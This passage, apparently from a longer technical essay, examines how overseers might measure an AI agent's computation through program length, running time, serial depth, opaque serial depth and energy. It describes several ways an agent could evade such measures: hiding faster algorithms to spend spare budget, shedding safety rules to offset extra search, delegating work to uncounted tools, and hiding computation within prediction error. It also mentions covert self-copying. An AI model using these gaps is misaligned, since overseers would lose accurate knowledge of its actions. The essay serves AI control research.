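(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

where O(…) means at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation. An internal Claude model found the main algorithm without human input, in 14 million tokens of output.

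Many other results assumed the hypothesis. For example, it implied that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network of n points takes exponential time in n. This may still be true, but the main reason to believe it is gone. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of n places, is close to what a delivery planner does. The best algorithm for it still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, because translating it into 3-SAT requires too many variables.

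The computation needed to solve 3-SAT in practice has not changed either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's settings that the algorithm still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. No computer could store an input that large. But an overseer who relied on the hypothesis to show that an agent could not have solved some large problem within its budget would now need a different argument, since someone may find a faster method that works at practical sizes.

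### What the task needs and what the program ran

Suppose the route planner's company uses the textbook algorithm to find the shortest distances between all pairs of 10,000 places. The program performs about 10¹² operations. If a meter on the chip counted them correctly in September 2026, the count is still correct after someone discovers a faster algorithm in October. It depends on the chip and on the definition of an operation, but not on what anyone knows about algorithms.

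The effort the task needs is much less certain. The program has to write down 10⁸ distances, so it needs at least about 10⁸ operations. Between 10⁸ and 10¹², the estimate depends on which algorithms people have found and whether they work well at this size. An overseer who set the budget by the best published method would have to change it whenever someone published a better one. The agent would also have a reason to keep its own discoveries secret. If it found a way to calculate the distances in 10¹⁰ operations and told nobody, it would still have a budget of 10¹² and could use the other 99% for something else.

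For a single decision, even the minimum number of steps is not a meaningful measure of the computation required. The program that outputs today's best delivery plan in the fewest steps already contains the plan and prints it. It would be useless tomorrow, and someone would have had to find the plan before writing the program, but neither fact affects its running time.

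## Adding program length to running time

A program that prints a stored delivery plan takes very few steps, but if the plan takes 8,000 bits to write down, the program must be about that long too. A measure of effort can therefore account for stored answers by counting a program's length as well as its running time.

### The shortest program

Andrey Kolmogorov suggested in 1965 that the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a string of symbols x, this length is its Kolmogorov complexity,

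K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed universal computer and |p| is the length of program p in bits. A string of a million ones has a low complexity, as Hutter (2007) explains in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, because a few words describe it. A typical random string has no description much shorter than itself.

Program length alone doesn't measure effort, because a very short program can run for a very long time. Fortnow, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity*, writes that the definition of Kolmogorov complexity makes complexity theorists cringe for this reason. If only length counts, the best program for solving sudokus is an exhaustive search, and the best program for adding two numbers counts up one at a time. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) gives both examples and uses program length and running time to define how difficult a task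 is.

### Why running time enters as a logarithm

Leonid Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log t : p produces x in t steps }.

The logarithm is to base 2, so doubling the running time adds the same amount as making the program one bit longer. This equivalence comes from Levin search, which runs all programs in parallel. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a version that works in phases.

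1. Write programs in a code in which no program is the beginning of another. The fractions 2^(−|p|) then add up to at most 1, so the search can give each program that share of its time.
2. In phase i, run every program of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. The whole phase takes at most 2^i steps.
3. A program that needs t steps finishes in phase i if t ≤ 2^(i−|p|), which is the same as |p| + log t ≤ i.
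4. All the phases up to i take fewer than 2^(i+1) steps together. The search therefore reaches the program's output after about 2^|p| × t steps, and the logarithm of that number is |p| + log t.

For example, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps has a total of 30. It gets about a millionth of the search's time, so it finishes after roughly 2³⁰, or a billion, search steps. A 10-bit program that runs for 2²⁰ steps also has a total of 30 and takes about as long to find.

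### The speed prior

Schmidhuber turned the same idea into a probability distribution, the speed prior. He postulated that everything too slow to compute within t steps should have a total probability proportional to 1/t. To sample from the speed prior, we toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, we let a computer run for at most 2^i steps. Whenever the computer needs the next bit of its program, we choose the bit with another toss and halve the limit. The speed prior of x is the probability that the output begins with x.

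Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that each program contributes about 2^(−2|p|)/t to this probability. Length counts twice, because each extra bit halves both the chance of guessing the program and the time it gets. They proposed a variant in which a program contributes

2^(−|p|)/t = 2^−(|p| + log t),

which matches the program cost exactly. The 20-bit program above has a weight of 2⁻³⁰ in the variant and about 2⁻⁵⁰ in Schmidhuber's version.

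When either prior is used to predict a sequence that some program can generate in polynomial time, the number of errors in the first n symbols grows only as log n. But no polynomial-time program can compute either prior. If one could, another program could use it to generate, also in polynomial time, a sequence in which every symbol is the opposite of the one predicted. The predictor would be wrong every time, which contradicts the limit on its errors.

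### The agent's program and the cheapest program

Kt is a minimum over all the programs that produce an output, and the agent may be running one that is much longer or slower. The route planner outputs the number of the best plan, from 1 to 1,000. Any such number fits in 10 bits, so the Kt of the output is 10 plus a small overhead, whether the planner scored all the candidates or picked one at random. If an agent compared a trillion plans and decided to do nothing, a penalty on the Kt of its output would be small despite the search. A compute penalty therefore has to be based on the length and running time of the program that the agent actually runs.

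Hernández-Orallo defines a measure that adds the length of an agent's program to the logarithm of the average number of steps it takes per trial. Time the agent spends asleep, waiting for something to happen, doesn't count. The measure uses the program's length before the trials begin. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* notes that a program could otherwise become extremely short by moving its code into memory.

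The designer also has to decide which data the agent can use without adding to the program's length. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) describes a conditional version, Kt(x | y), in which the program can read some data y that doesn't count toward its length. For a delivery planner, y would include the map and the day's orders. It could also include the network's weights, but then the length would leave out most of what the planner has learned.

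### Why exhaustive search is cheap

Suppose a company can choose between two planners. The first generates every plan it can and returns the one with the highest score. The second has a longer program, with rules about which plans to avoid, when to ask a person and when to stop searching.

| Planner | Program length | Steps | Time at 10¹⁴ steps per second | Program cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 2,000 bits | 2⁶⁰ | 3.2 hours | 2,060 |
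| Careful and modest | 10,000 bits | 2³⁰ | 0.00001 seconds | 10,030 |

The modest planner does a billionth of the work, but its program length plus the log of its running time is almost five times as large. The exhaustive planner would have to run for 2⁸⁰³⁰ steps to reach the same total. If a penalty applied to this total, an agent could delete a 100-bit safety rule and search 2¹⁰⁰ times as long without increasing its penalty. The speed prior has the same bias. Filan and colleagues' version gives the exhaustive planner 2⁷⁹⁷⁰ times the weight of the modest one, and Schmidhuber's version, which counts length twice, gives it about 2¹⁵⁹⁷⁰ times the weight.

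Measures like Levin's add only the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* that giving time so little weight permits exponentially long computations. An experiment in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* shows how much a program can improve with a small increase in such a measure. The program has to choose which of two panels has fewer dots, so it picks random points on each panel and checks how many land on a dot. It is right 57.5% of the time with one point per panel, 74.6% with 10 points, and 86.75% with 100. Going from one point to 100 adds less than 7 to the measure.

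The logarithm would also change the ticket machine, in which each ticket stands for a plan. At 0.02 per ticket, the player buys five tickets on average and pays 0.10. If the player instead paid 0.02 each time the number of tickets doubled, 0.10 would pay for 32 tickets and 0.20 for 1,024. The player would still stop eventually, because ticket values cannot exceed 1 and the gains shrink quickly. But if each doubling of the search improved the best plan by a fixed amount greater than the price, the agent would never have a reason to stop.

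For the route planner, running time adds almost nothing to the total. Its billion parameters take up 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits at 16 bits each, while the 10¹⁵ FLOPs of a decision add about 50 bits. Scoring a million candidates instead of 1,000 would add 10 more. Removing a single parameter would subtract 16 bits, enough to offset 65,536 times as much search. Storing every parameter in 8 bits would subtract 8 billion, so an agent trying to lower its total would compress its weights rather than cut back its search.

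### Changing the formula

The simplest fix is to add the running time itself instead of its logarithm. Fortnow describes a related measure by Eric Allender that does this. The total would then be about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for the exhaustive planner and about 1.1 × 10⁹ for the modest one, so the exhaustive planner would correctly get the larger total. However, the total would no longer describe how long a search takes to find the program, and program length would hardly matter. The route planner's weights would make up about 0.002% of the total for one decision. Storing 100 million finished plans, at 8,000 bits each, would add less than a thousandth of that total. In practice this measure is a count of steps, and it depends on the machine as much as any other such count.

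A designer could instead keep the logarithm and give it more weight, using |p| + w log t. The exhaustive planner then has a larger total than the modest one if w is above 267. At w = 300, the totals are 20,000 and 19,000. But the designer has to know roughly how long the programs are before choosing w. For the route planner, a weight of 300 raises the running-time term for a decision to about 15,000, which is still negligible beside 16 billion. Whatever the weight, going from one year of search to two adds the same amount as going from one second to two, and an agent can offset either increase by shortening its program.

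The third option is to fix the program, including its weights, and count only the steps it takes. The agent then gains nothing by shortening its program, but a safety rule still adds to the count if it takes time to run. This measure cannot compare different programs, and it leaves out whatever the designers or the training process stored in the program beforehand.

Fixing the program also achieves little if that program can write and run others. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* considers an agent that tries all possible programs, keeps the best and uses it from then on. The agent's own program never changes. Suppose the search takes 2⁴⁰ steps and the program it finds takes 2²⁰ steps per decision. Over 2³⁰ decisions, the search adds only 2¹⁰ steps to the average, or about 0.1%. A penalty on the average would barely reflect the search, so the designer would have to penalize the total as it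 accumulates. Even the total would omit computation that the agent delegates to a program whose steps aren't counted, which is the loophole that *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes.

### Measuring the difficulty of finding something

The sum of a program's length and the base-2 logarithm of its running time depends less on the machine than a plain count of steps does. Checking whether a million-letter word is a palindrome takes about 170,000 times as many steps on a one-tape Turing machine as on a two-tape machine, but this adds only 17 to the sum. Lu and Oliveira note that a universal machine may need about log t times as many steps as the machine it simulates, where t is the number of steps the simulated machine takes. For a program of 2⁶⁰ steps, that is a factor of about 60, which adds about 6.

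Hutter explains that changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the output. The constant is roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This is a small correction for very complex objects, but it could reverse the order of the two planners. The modest planner could be the shorter one in a language with a built-in command for its rules.

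Kt is also computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. To prove that a program is the shortest one that prints x, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of these may run forever without our being able to tell. With Kt, a program that contains x and prints it gives an upper limit on the total of length and log running time. Every other program needs to run only until its own total passes that limit. For a plan of 8,000 bits, this search could take more than 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ steps, so it is possible only in principle. The total for a known agent is much easier to find, since an overseer can read the program's length from its file and count its steps.

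The measure is best for describing how hard it is to find something from scratch. Lu and Oliveira give the example of finding a prime number with n binary digits without using random numbers. When they wrote, the fastest known method took about 2^(n/2) steps. This method's program is short, so the 1,000-digit prime it finds has a Kt of not much more than 500, compared with about 1,000 for a program that stores the prime. Conversely, if for every n there were an n-digit prime with a Kt of only n/4, Levin search would find one in about 2^(n/4) steps.

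These amounts of computation do not always add up across tasks. Goldberg and colleagues discuss functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be one. Someone who starts with the primes needs little computation to get their product, but someone who starts with the product has to factor it to get the primes. If an overseer measured the computation needed for each result separately, given the ones before it, the total could depend on the order in which the agent produced them.

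Past experience also changes how long it takes to find a solution. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, apply Levin's bound to language models that can check their answers. They prove that training can speed up the search for a solution by a factor of at most 2^I, where I is the number of bits that the training data shares with the solution. They also prove that if running time isn't penalized, a system can solve such tasks by brute force without learning anything.

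In this sense the totals for the two planners are correct. A search with no prior information about planning would need about 2²⁰⁶⁰ steps to find and run the exhaustive planner, and about 2¹⁰⁰³⁰ to find and run the modest one. By Achille and Soatto's rule, training data that shared 9,000 bits with the modest planner could reduce the steps needed for that planner to about 2¹⁰³⁰, and the search might then find it first.

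## Total work and serial depth

A count of operations doesn't show how many of them could have run at the same time. Computer scientists therefore describe a parallel computation with two numbers. Its work, W, is the total number of operations. Its serial depth, D, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers one at a time has a work of 7 and a depth of 7. Adding them in pairs, then adding the four sums in pairs, and then adding the last two sums also takes 7 additions, but the depth is 3. In general, adding n numbers this way has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

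### Brent's bound

Richard Brent proved in 1974 that p processors can finish a computation in at most

W/p + D

steps, if each operation takes one step and moving data takes no time. To see why, sort the operations into D levels, so that each operation needs only results from earlier levels. If a level contains w operations, p processors finish it in w/p steps, rounded up, which is less than w/p + 1. Adding up the D levels gives the bound. No schedule can take fewer than W/p steps or fewer than D, so the bound is at most twice the best possible time.

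The route planner can use its 10¹⁵ FLOPs in parallel or in sequence. Suppose the longest chain in one pass of its network is 1,680 operations, which is realistic for a network of its size. If the planner scores 1,000 plans side by side and then compares the scores in pairs, the comparisons add ten rounds, for a depth of 1,690. If it instead refines one plan 1,000 times, with each pass starting from the previous pass's result, the total work is the same but the depth is 1,680,000, about a thousand times greater.

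A chip that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and takes a billion steps per second performs 10⁵ operations per step. The table gives Brent's bound in seconds.

| Chips | Operations per step | 1,000 plans side by side | One plan refined 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁵ | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10⁸ | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹¹ | 0.000012 | 0.0017 |

On one chip, the two methods would use the same number of FLOPs and take the same time. On a million chips, refining one plan takes about 140 times as long as the other method. Real chips would be much slower than this because they would spend most of their time exchanging data.

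### Problems that resist parallel computation

Adding numbers one at a time has a large depth only because of the method, but some other problems seem to need a large depth whatever the method. Theorists consider a problem parallelizable if it belongs to the class NC, meaning that a polynomial number of processors can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of log n. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a recent addition to the class, the problem of pairing up the members of two groups when only some pairings are allowed, such as n vans with n jobs. Fast parallel methods from the 1980s needed random numbers, but in June 2026 five researchers posted one that does not.

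The problems in P that seem hardest to parallelize are called P-complete. Every problem in P translates efficiently into each of them, so a fast parallel method for one would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given circuit of logic gates on a given input. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, and nobody knows a fast parallel method that works for all circuits.

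Planning under uncertainty is also P-complete. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved this in 1987 for finding the best policy in a Markov decision process, where each action earns a reward and leads to the next state with known probabilities. They also proved that the problem parallelizes well if the outcome of every action is certain. With fixed travel times, for example, a planner could find the best routes of up to two roads between all pairs of places, join those into routes of up to four roads, and have the best routes of up to 1,024 roads after ten rounds. If vans might break down or get stuck in traffic, the usual method works backwards from the end of the day, because the value of each decision depends on the values of later ones.

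All of this depends on the conjecture that P and NC are different. If they are the same, every problem in P has a fast parallel method. The conjecture still appears to be open after the results of 2026. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) discusses the November proof that a quantity called the permanent needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. According to the post, the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. Separating P from NC would require one. In the proof's algebraic setting, every polynomial-size circuit also has an equivalent of depth only about (log n)², so inherently serial problems do not arise there. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not settle the conjecture either, because it concerns the total time needed for 3-SAT.

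### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress on many important machine learning problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting how physical systems change, requires longer chains of steps and not only more parallel computation. It gives sudoku as an example. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but a solver can fill in many squares of the easy ones independently, while each square of the hard one depends on others.

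As evidence, they construct certain Markov decision processes and prove, assuming the conjecture, that even carrying out an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial. They also cite experiments by other researchers. On four sets of mathematics questions, language models did better by writing longer chains of reasoning than by spending the same number of tokens on several answers and taking a majority vote. In a simulation of a humanoid robot, a network with eight layers of 256 neurons outperformed one with four layers of 4,096, although the wider network has roughly a hundred times as many weights. They also cite a program that plays the board game Hex better when it searches more nodes, but this is weaker evidence because extra nodes add work as well as depth.

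Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only the worst cases. A parallel method might solve most cases that occur in practice, or find answers that are good enough. For problems harder than those in P, the main obstacle is likely to be an exponential amount of work.

### Transformers with and without written steps

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and read them back as input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves how much this adds to what a transformer can compute.

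Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, even if its width grows polynomially with the length n of its input. AC⁰ contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth can solve with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. Such a transformer therefore cannot determine whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd number of ones. If the precision can grow with log n and the numbers are fixed-point, the transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a slightly larger class whose circuits can also use gates that output the majority value of their inputs.

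A transformer that writes out T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, provided T is polynomial in the input's length. In the proof, each token records one gate's output. To produce the next token, the transformer looks up and combines the two earlier values that the next gate needs. Each pass has a small depth, but the chain across all the passes can be T gates long. So a polynomial number of steps is enough for every problem in P.

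A very short chain of thought does not expand the class of problems that a fixed-precision model can solve. If the model writes only log₂ n tokens, each a 0 or a 1, there are n possible texts. A circuit of fixed depth can check all of them in parallel and use the one the model would have written.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to apply a series of shuffles to five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. Transformers that wrote down intermediate results did well, but those trained to predict the same results without reading them back did not. This task is in NC because a program can combine the shuffles in pairs, but a fixed number of layers is probably too few even for this pairwise method.

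The theorems describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, which training might not find. But they help explain why, in an earlier experiment, a model gained nothing by writing a row of dots as long as its reasoning would have been. Unlike reasoning, dots do not carry results from one pass to the next.

### Opaque serial depth

A chain of thought is also useful to overseers, who can read it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a measure of how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing anything down. They describe the model as a circuit, in which gates perform operations and wires carry numbers between them. They allow two kinds of gate:

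- associative operations on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger one
- functions of one number that are made up of smooth pieces, such as the exponential function.

A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to an output. For a network that has S parameters and computes the function f,

Depth(f) = the smallest depth of any circuit that computes f and has a size polynomial in S.

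The size limit excludes lookup tables, which store the answer to every possible input of n bits and need roughly 2ⁿ gates but a depth of only about n. Taking the smallest depth makes the measure independent of how an engineer wrote the program. Finding that minimum is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one circuit and use its depth as an upper bound.

The small example network has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding four numbers in pairs has a depth of 2.

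| Layer | Multiplying by weights | Adding | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

To get from depth to opaque serial depth, they mark some points in the computation as interpretable, such as the tokens a language model writes, and measure the longest path between those points. For the smallest of four models in Google's Gemma 3 family, which has 1 billion parameters, the limit is

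4,370 + 8 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, this is 4,490. The limit for the largest, with 27 billion parameters, is 11,662, only 2.6 times as high.

Changes in design can have much larger effects. If a model fed its internal numbers back into itself for 1,000 steps instead of writing tokens, its opaque serial depth would be about 1,000 times as great, unless people could interpret those numbers. A model that stored such numbers in permanent memory could keep adding steps, so its design alone would not limit its opaque serial depth.

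Opaque serial depth starts counting again at every token, so it doesn't measure all the computation behind a decision. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model could carry out a chain of up to 45 million operations while writing 10,000 tokens, but its opaque serial depth would still be at most 4,490. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intended this, because they want models to reason at length where people can follow them. A limit on opaque serial depth would therefore let an agent reason indefinitely, provided it wrote its reasoning down. The measure also depends on someone's judgment of what is interpretable, and "interpretable" has no precise definition.

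### Redwood Research's variant

The AI safety organization Redwood Research proposed a more specific version in 2026. It treats a model's tokens as interpretable if the model first learned their meanings from material that people can understand, even if later training makes the text hard to read. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before training a model. A gate can be any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. Redwood Research chose a fixed limit because a polynomial limit is meaningful only for a family of networks of increasing size, not for a single one.

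For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ tokens⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A network with 24 layers, each 2,048 numbers wide, has about 1.2 billion parameters, slightly more than the route planner's. When it reads a plan of 500 tokens, its depth is

24 × (4 × 11 + 9 + 17) = 24 × 70 = 1,680.

The choice of gates has a large effect on the calculated depth. Redwood Research calculates a depth of 1,954 for the Gemma model, compared with 4,490 from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Redwood's figure is lower because its gates can combine several operations into one and handle two 16-bit numbers at once, and because its circuit performs more operations in parallel. The model would meet a depth cap of 2,000 under Redwood's definition but exceed it under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition.

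The variant also excludes people and tools from the system it measures. If the route planner sends a problem to the remote solver and gets an answer back as text, the solver's chain of operations does not count, however long it is. A group of AI agents counts as one system, but messages they exchange in ordinary text do not lengthen the opaque chain.

Redwood Research admits that the measure gives a misleading result for the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each of the model's 61 layers runs a small calculation twice to rescale 16 numbers, and each run adds 100 to the depth. Together these runs add 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200, more than the total depth of most similar models. The calculations use few FLOPs and no learned weights, so no dangerous reasoning can happen in them. Redwood Research suggests that a better measure might give more weight to the parts of a chain that use more FLOPs.

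### What each cap restrains

A cap on depth does little to limit a search that can run in parallel. Comparing a trillion scores in pairs takes only 40 rounds, so with a depth of 1,720 the route planner could score a trillion plans and choose the best. This would take 10²⁴ FLOPs, a thousand times as many as the planner's training took. On the ticket machine, the same cap would let the player buy a trillion tickets at once. About a billion of them would be above 0.999, the range containing the plans that exploit a mistake in the goal. A cap on work does limit this kind of search, because every extra candidate counts toward it.

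However, a cap on total work allows long chains of sequential steps, which can find plans that a broad search would miss. Suppose a delivery plan consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, and scoring it reveals only the first wrong one. A planner that scores one plan at a time can correct the first mistake before scoring the plan again, so it needs at most 100 evaluations. A planner that must choose all its candidates in advance needs 2^(m−1) of them to be sure of getting the first m choices right, because one candidate must already have the first m − 1 right. The table shows what the planner can achieve with 1,000 evaluations, or 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

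| Rounds, one after another | Plans scored in each round | Choices it is sure to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 1 | All 100 |

Even a trillion plans would settle only 40 choices in a single round. A cap on depth therefore limits planning in which each decision depends on the results of earlier ones. Redwood Research expects this kind of planning to be necessary for many of the most worrying things an AI system might do in secret, such as setting up an unauthorized copy of itself, because the system would have to develop a strategy and keep revising it.

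An agent penalized only for total work could still revise a single plan many times if it considered fewer alternatives. If it were penalized only for serial depth, it could compare an enormous number of plans without revising them. A designer could limit both. Redwood Research suggests tracking the total FLOPs of any group of models that communicate without readable text, since models running in parallel can add a great deal of work with little extra depth.

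## Energy and heat as a measure of computation

Work and serial depth both depend on what counts as a single operation, but we can measure energy without defining one. An electricity meter registers the energy used by integer arithmetic and data movement as well as FLOPs, and it would even register the energy used by a building's heating system that an agent had turned into a calculator. However, a cap on energy does not necessarily cap the number of steps in a computation. Physics sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing information, and a computation can have many steps that erase nothing.

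### Landauer's bound

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was before, so two possible states become one. The laws that govern individual atoms never merge states in this way. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore survive somewhere outside the memory cell, and it usually ends up in the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit releases at least

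kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

More generally, a step that turns n equally likely states into m equally likely states releases at least kT ln(n/m) of heat (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026, *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*). A NOT gate turns two states into two states, so its minimum is kT ln 1, or zero. An AND gate that discards its inputs loses information, because three of the four inputs give the same output. If the inputs are random, the uncertainty about the gate's state falls from 2 bits to 0.81 bits, so the gate must release at least 1.19 kT ln 2 of heat.

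Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty here. It is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all possible states, where p is the probability of each. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so erasing it can release as little as 47% of Landauer's figure. If a bit is certain to be 0 already, setting it to 0 need not release any heat.

### Reversible computing

Landauer expected most computations to include many steps that merge states, so that the minimum heat would grow in proportion to the number of steps. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid this. Any Turing machine can be rewritten so that each of its states has only one possible predecessor. The new machine works in three stages:

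1. It carries out the original computation and records every step on a spare tape.
2. It copies the answer onto a blank part of its memory.
3. It runs the first stage backwards, which returns the spare tape to its blank state without erasing anything.

The reversible machine finishes with the input and the answer, and takes only a few times as many steps as the original. But it needs much more memory. If each of the route planner's 10¹⁵ operations overwrote a 32-bit number, the record of one decision would fill about 4,000 terabytes. Later methods use less memory but take more time. Condon and colleagues note that nobody knows whether a reversible machine can always match the original in both time and memory, up to constant factors.

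A machine with no energy to drive it forward would also move back and forth at random between its steps. It would need about t² moves to complete t steps, or 10³⁰ for the planner. Bennett proposed a small push at every step. This uses energy in proportion to t, but the energy per step can be far below kT ln 2.

The machine also has to clear its old input before starting another problem. If the planner receives 1,000 candidate plans of 8,000 bits each, erasing them releases at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules of heat. That minimum depends on the size of the input and would be the same if the planner performed a thousand times as many operations on each plan. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, assumes as an axiom that reversible computation dissipates no energy. Engineers have built some reversible devices, but Condon and colleagues say they are not ready for widespread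 use.

### Finite speed and unexpected inputs

Real computers have to finish in a reasonable time, and they release far more heat than Landauer's bound requires. Stochastic thermodynamics, a branch of physics that developed over the past few decades, describes such systems. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call Landauer's bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers, because a device can reach the bound only if nothing restricts how it works. In units of kT ln 2, the heat a device releases is

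heat = (entropy before − entropy after) + entropy production.

The difference in brackets, called the Landauer cost, depends only on the computation and its inputs. Entropy production is never negative and represents energy that nobody can recover.

Condon and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a single particle in a cylinder. The particle stands for a 1 in the top half and a 0 in the bottom half. Pushing a piston slowly down to the middle erases the bit, because the particle must now be in the bottom half. This takes work and releases heat, but letting the piston rise slowly returns all the work. If the piston moves too fast, some of the work cannot be recovered.

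For many systems, physicists can calculate the least entropy that a fast process must produce. One result that Wolpert and colleagues review is

entropy production ≥ (Σ |p₀ − p₁|)² / 2A,

in units of kT instead of kT ln 2. Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of each state before and after, and A is the average number of times the system jumps between physical states along the way. For a random bit that a device sets to 0, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the process allows 100 jumps on average, the minimum extra loss is 0.005 kT, less than 1% of the Landauer cost. If it is so quick that there is only one jump, the minimum is 0.5 kT, or 72% of the Landauer cost.

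A device also wastes energy when its inputs differ from those that suit it best. Let q₀ be the input distribution for which the device produces the least entropy, and q₁ the output distribution that results. On inputs with distribution p₀, the device produces an additional

D(p₀‖q₀) − D(p₁‖q₁),

where D(p‖q), the sum of p log₂(p/q), measures how far apart two distributions are. This is the mismatch cost. The table gives the heat from erasing one bit, in units of kT ln 2, for devices that are otherwise perfect and run infinitely slowly.

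| Inputs that suit the device | Actual inputs | Landauer cost | Mismatch cost | Total heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% zeros | 50% zeros | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% zeros | 90% zeros | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 90% zeros | 90% zeros | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 90% zeros | 50% zeros | 1 | 0.74 | 1.74 |

The last two devices perform the same operation, but one releases almost four times as much heat as the other because its inputs are less predictable and differ from those it was designed for.

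Modern chips can't avoid mismatch entirely. A clock makes the chip repeat the same physical process every cycle, but the probabilities of the chip's states change between cycles, so the process can't match them every time. Schaefer, Ansbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthened second law for periodic processes*, derived a minimum for the loss from mismatch that holds for any hardware. This minimum is above zero whenever the repeated step merges states, unless the probabilities are already stable at the start.

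However, this minimum does not keep growing with the number of steps. One of their examples is a machine that reads binary digits and tracks whether the number so far is divisible by three. For random digits, their formula gives a minimum that levels off at about 1.6 bits, or 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules, whether the machine reads a thousand digits or a trillion. A real machine's losses would keep growing, by an amount that depends on how it is built.

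The heat a circuit produces also depends on how its gates are arranged. Condon and colleagues compare two circuits of AND gates that check whether n random bits are all 1. One combines the bits in pairs, forming a tree, and the other combines them in a single chain. The tree is much shallower, but its entropy production grows in proportion to n, while the chain's stays below a constant. After the first few bits, the chain's running result is almost always 0, so clearing it takes little energy. In the tree, half the gates combine two input bits, and their results are much less predictable. Condon and colleagues also describe a circuit that sorts a randomly ordered list with no entropy production. These results assume ideal gates that run infinitely slowly, so they do not predict how much electricity an actual chip uses, but they do rule out a general law that converts heat into a number of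 operations.

### How far chips are from the bound

The route planner uses 7,000 joules for 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or 7 × 10⁻¹² joules each. If every operation erased 32 bits, Landauer's bound for the whole decision would be

10¹⁵ × 32 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 10⁻⁴ joules.

The chip uses about 76 million times as much. Nearly all of the measured energy therefore reflects how engineers build chips, including the voltages they use and the distances data travels. Wolpert and colleagues report that the ribosomes in living cells come much closer to the bound, within about a factor of ten.

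When the hardware and software are fixed, energy use tracks the work closely. *TokenJoule* (2026) predicts the energy use of language models from published data about the chip, without fitting to measurements of the models. In 127 tests on a single Nvidia A100 chip, its average error was 3.4% for generating text and 4.4% for training. An overseer could compare such a prediction with the metered energy use to look for computation an agent had not reported. For the planner, an error of 3.4% is 238 joules, enough to hide 34 extra candidates.

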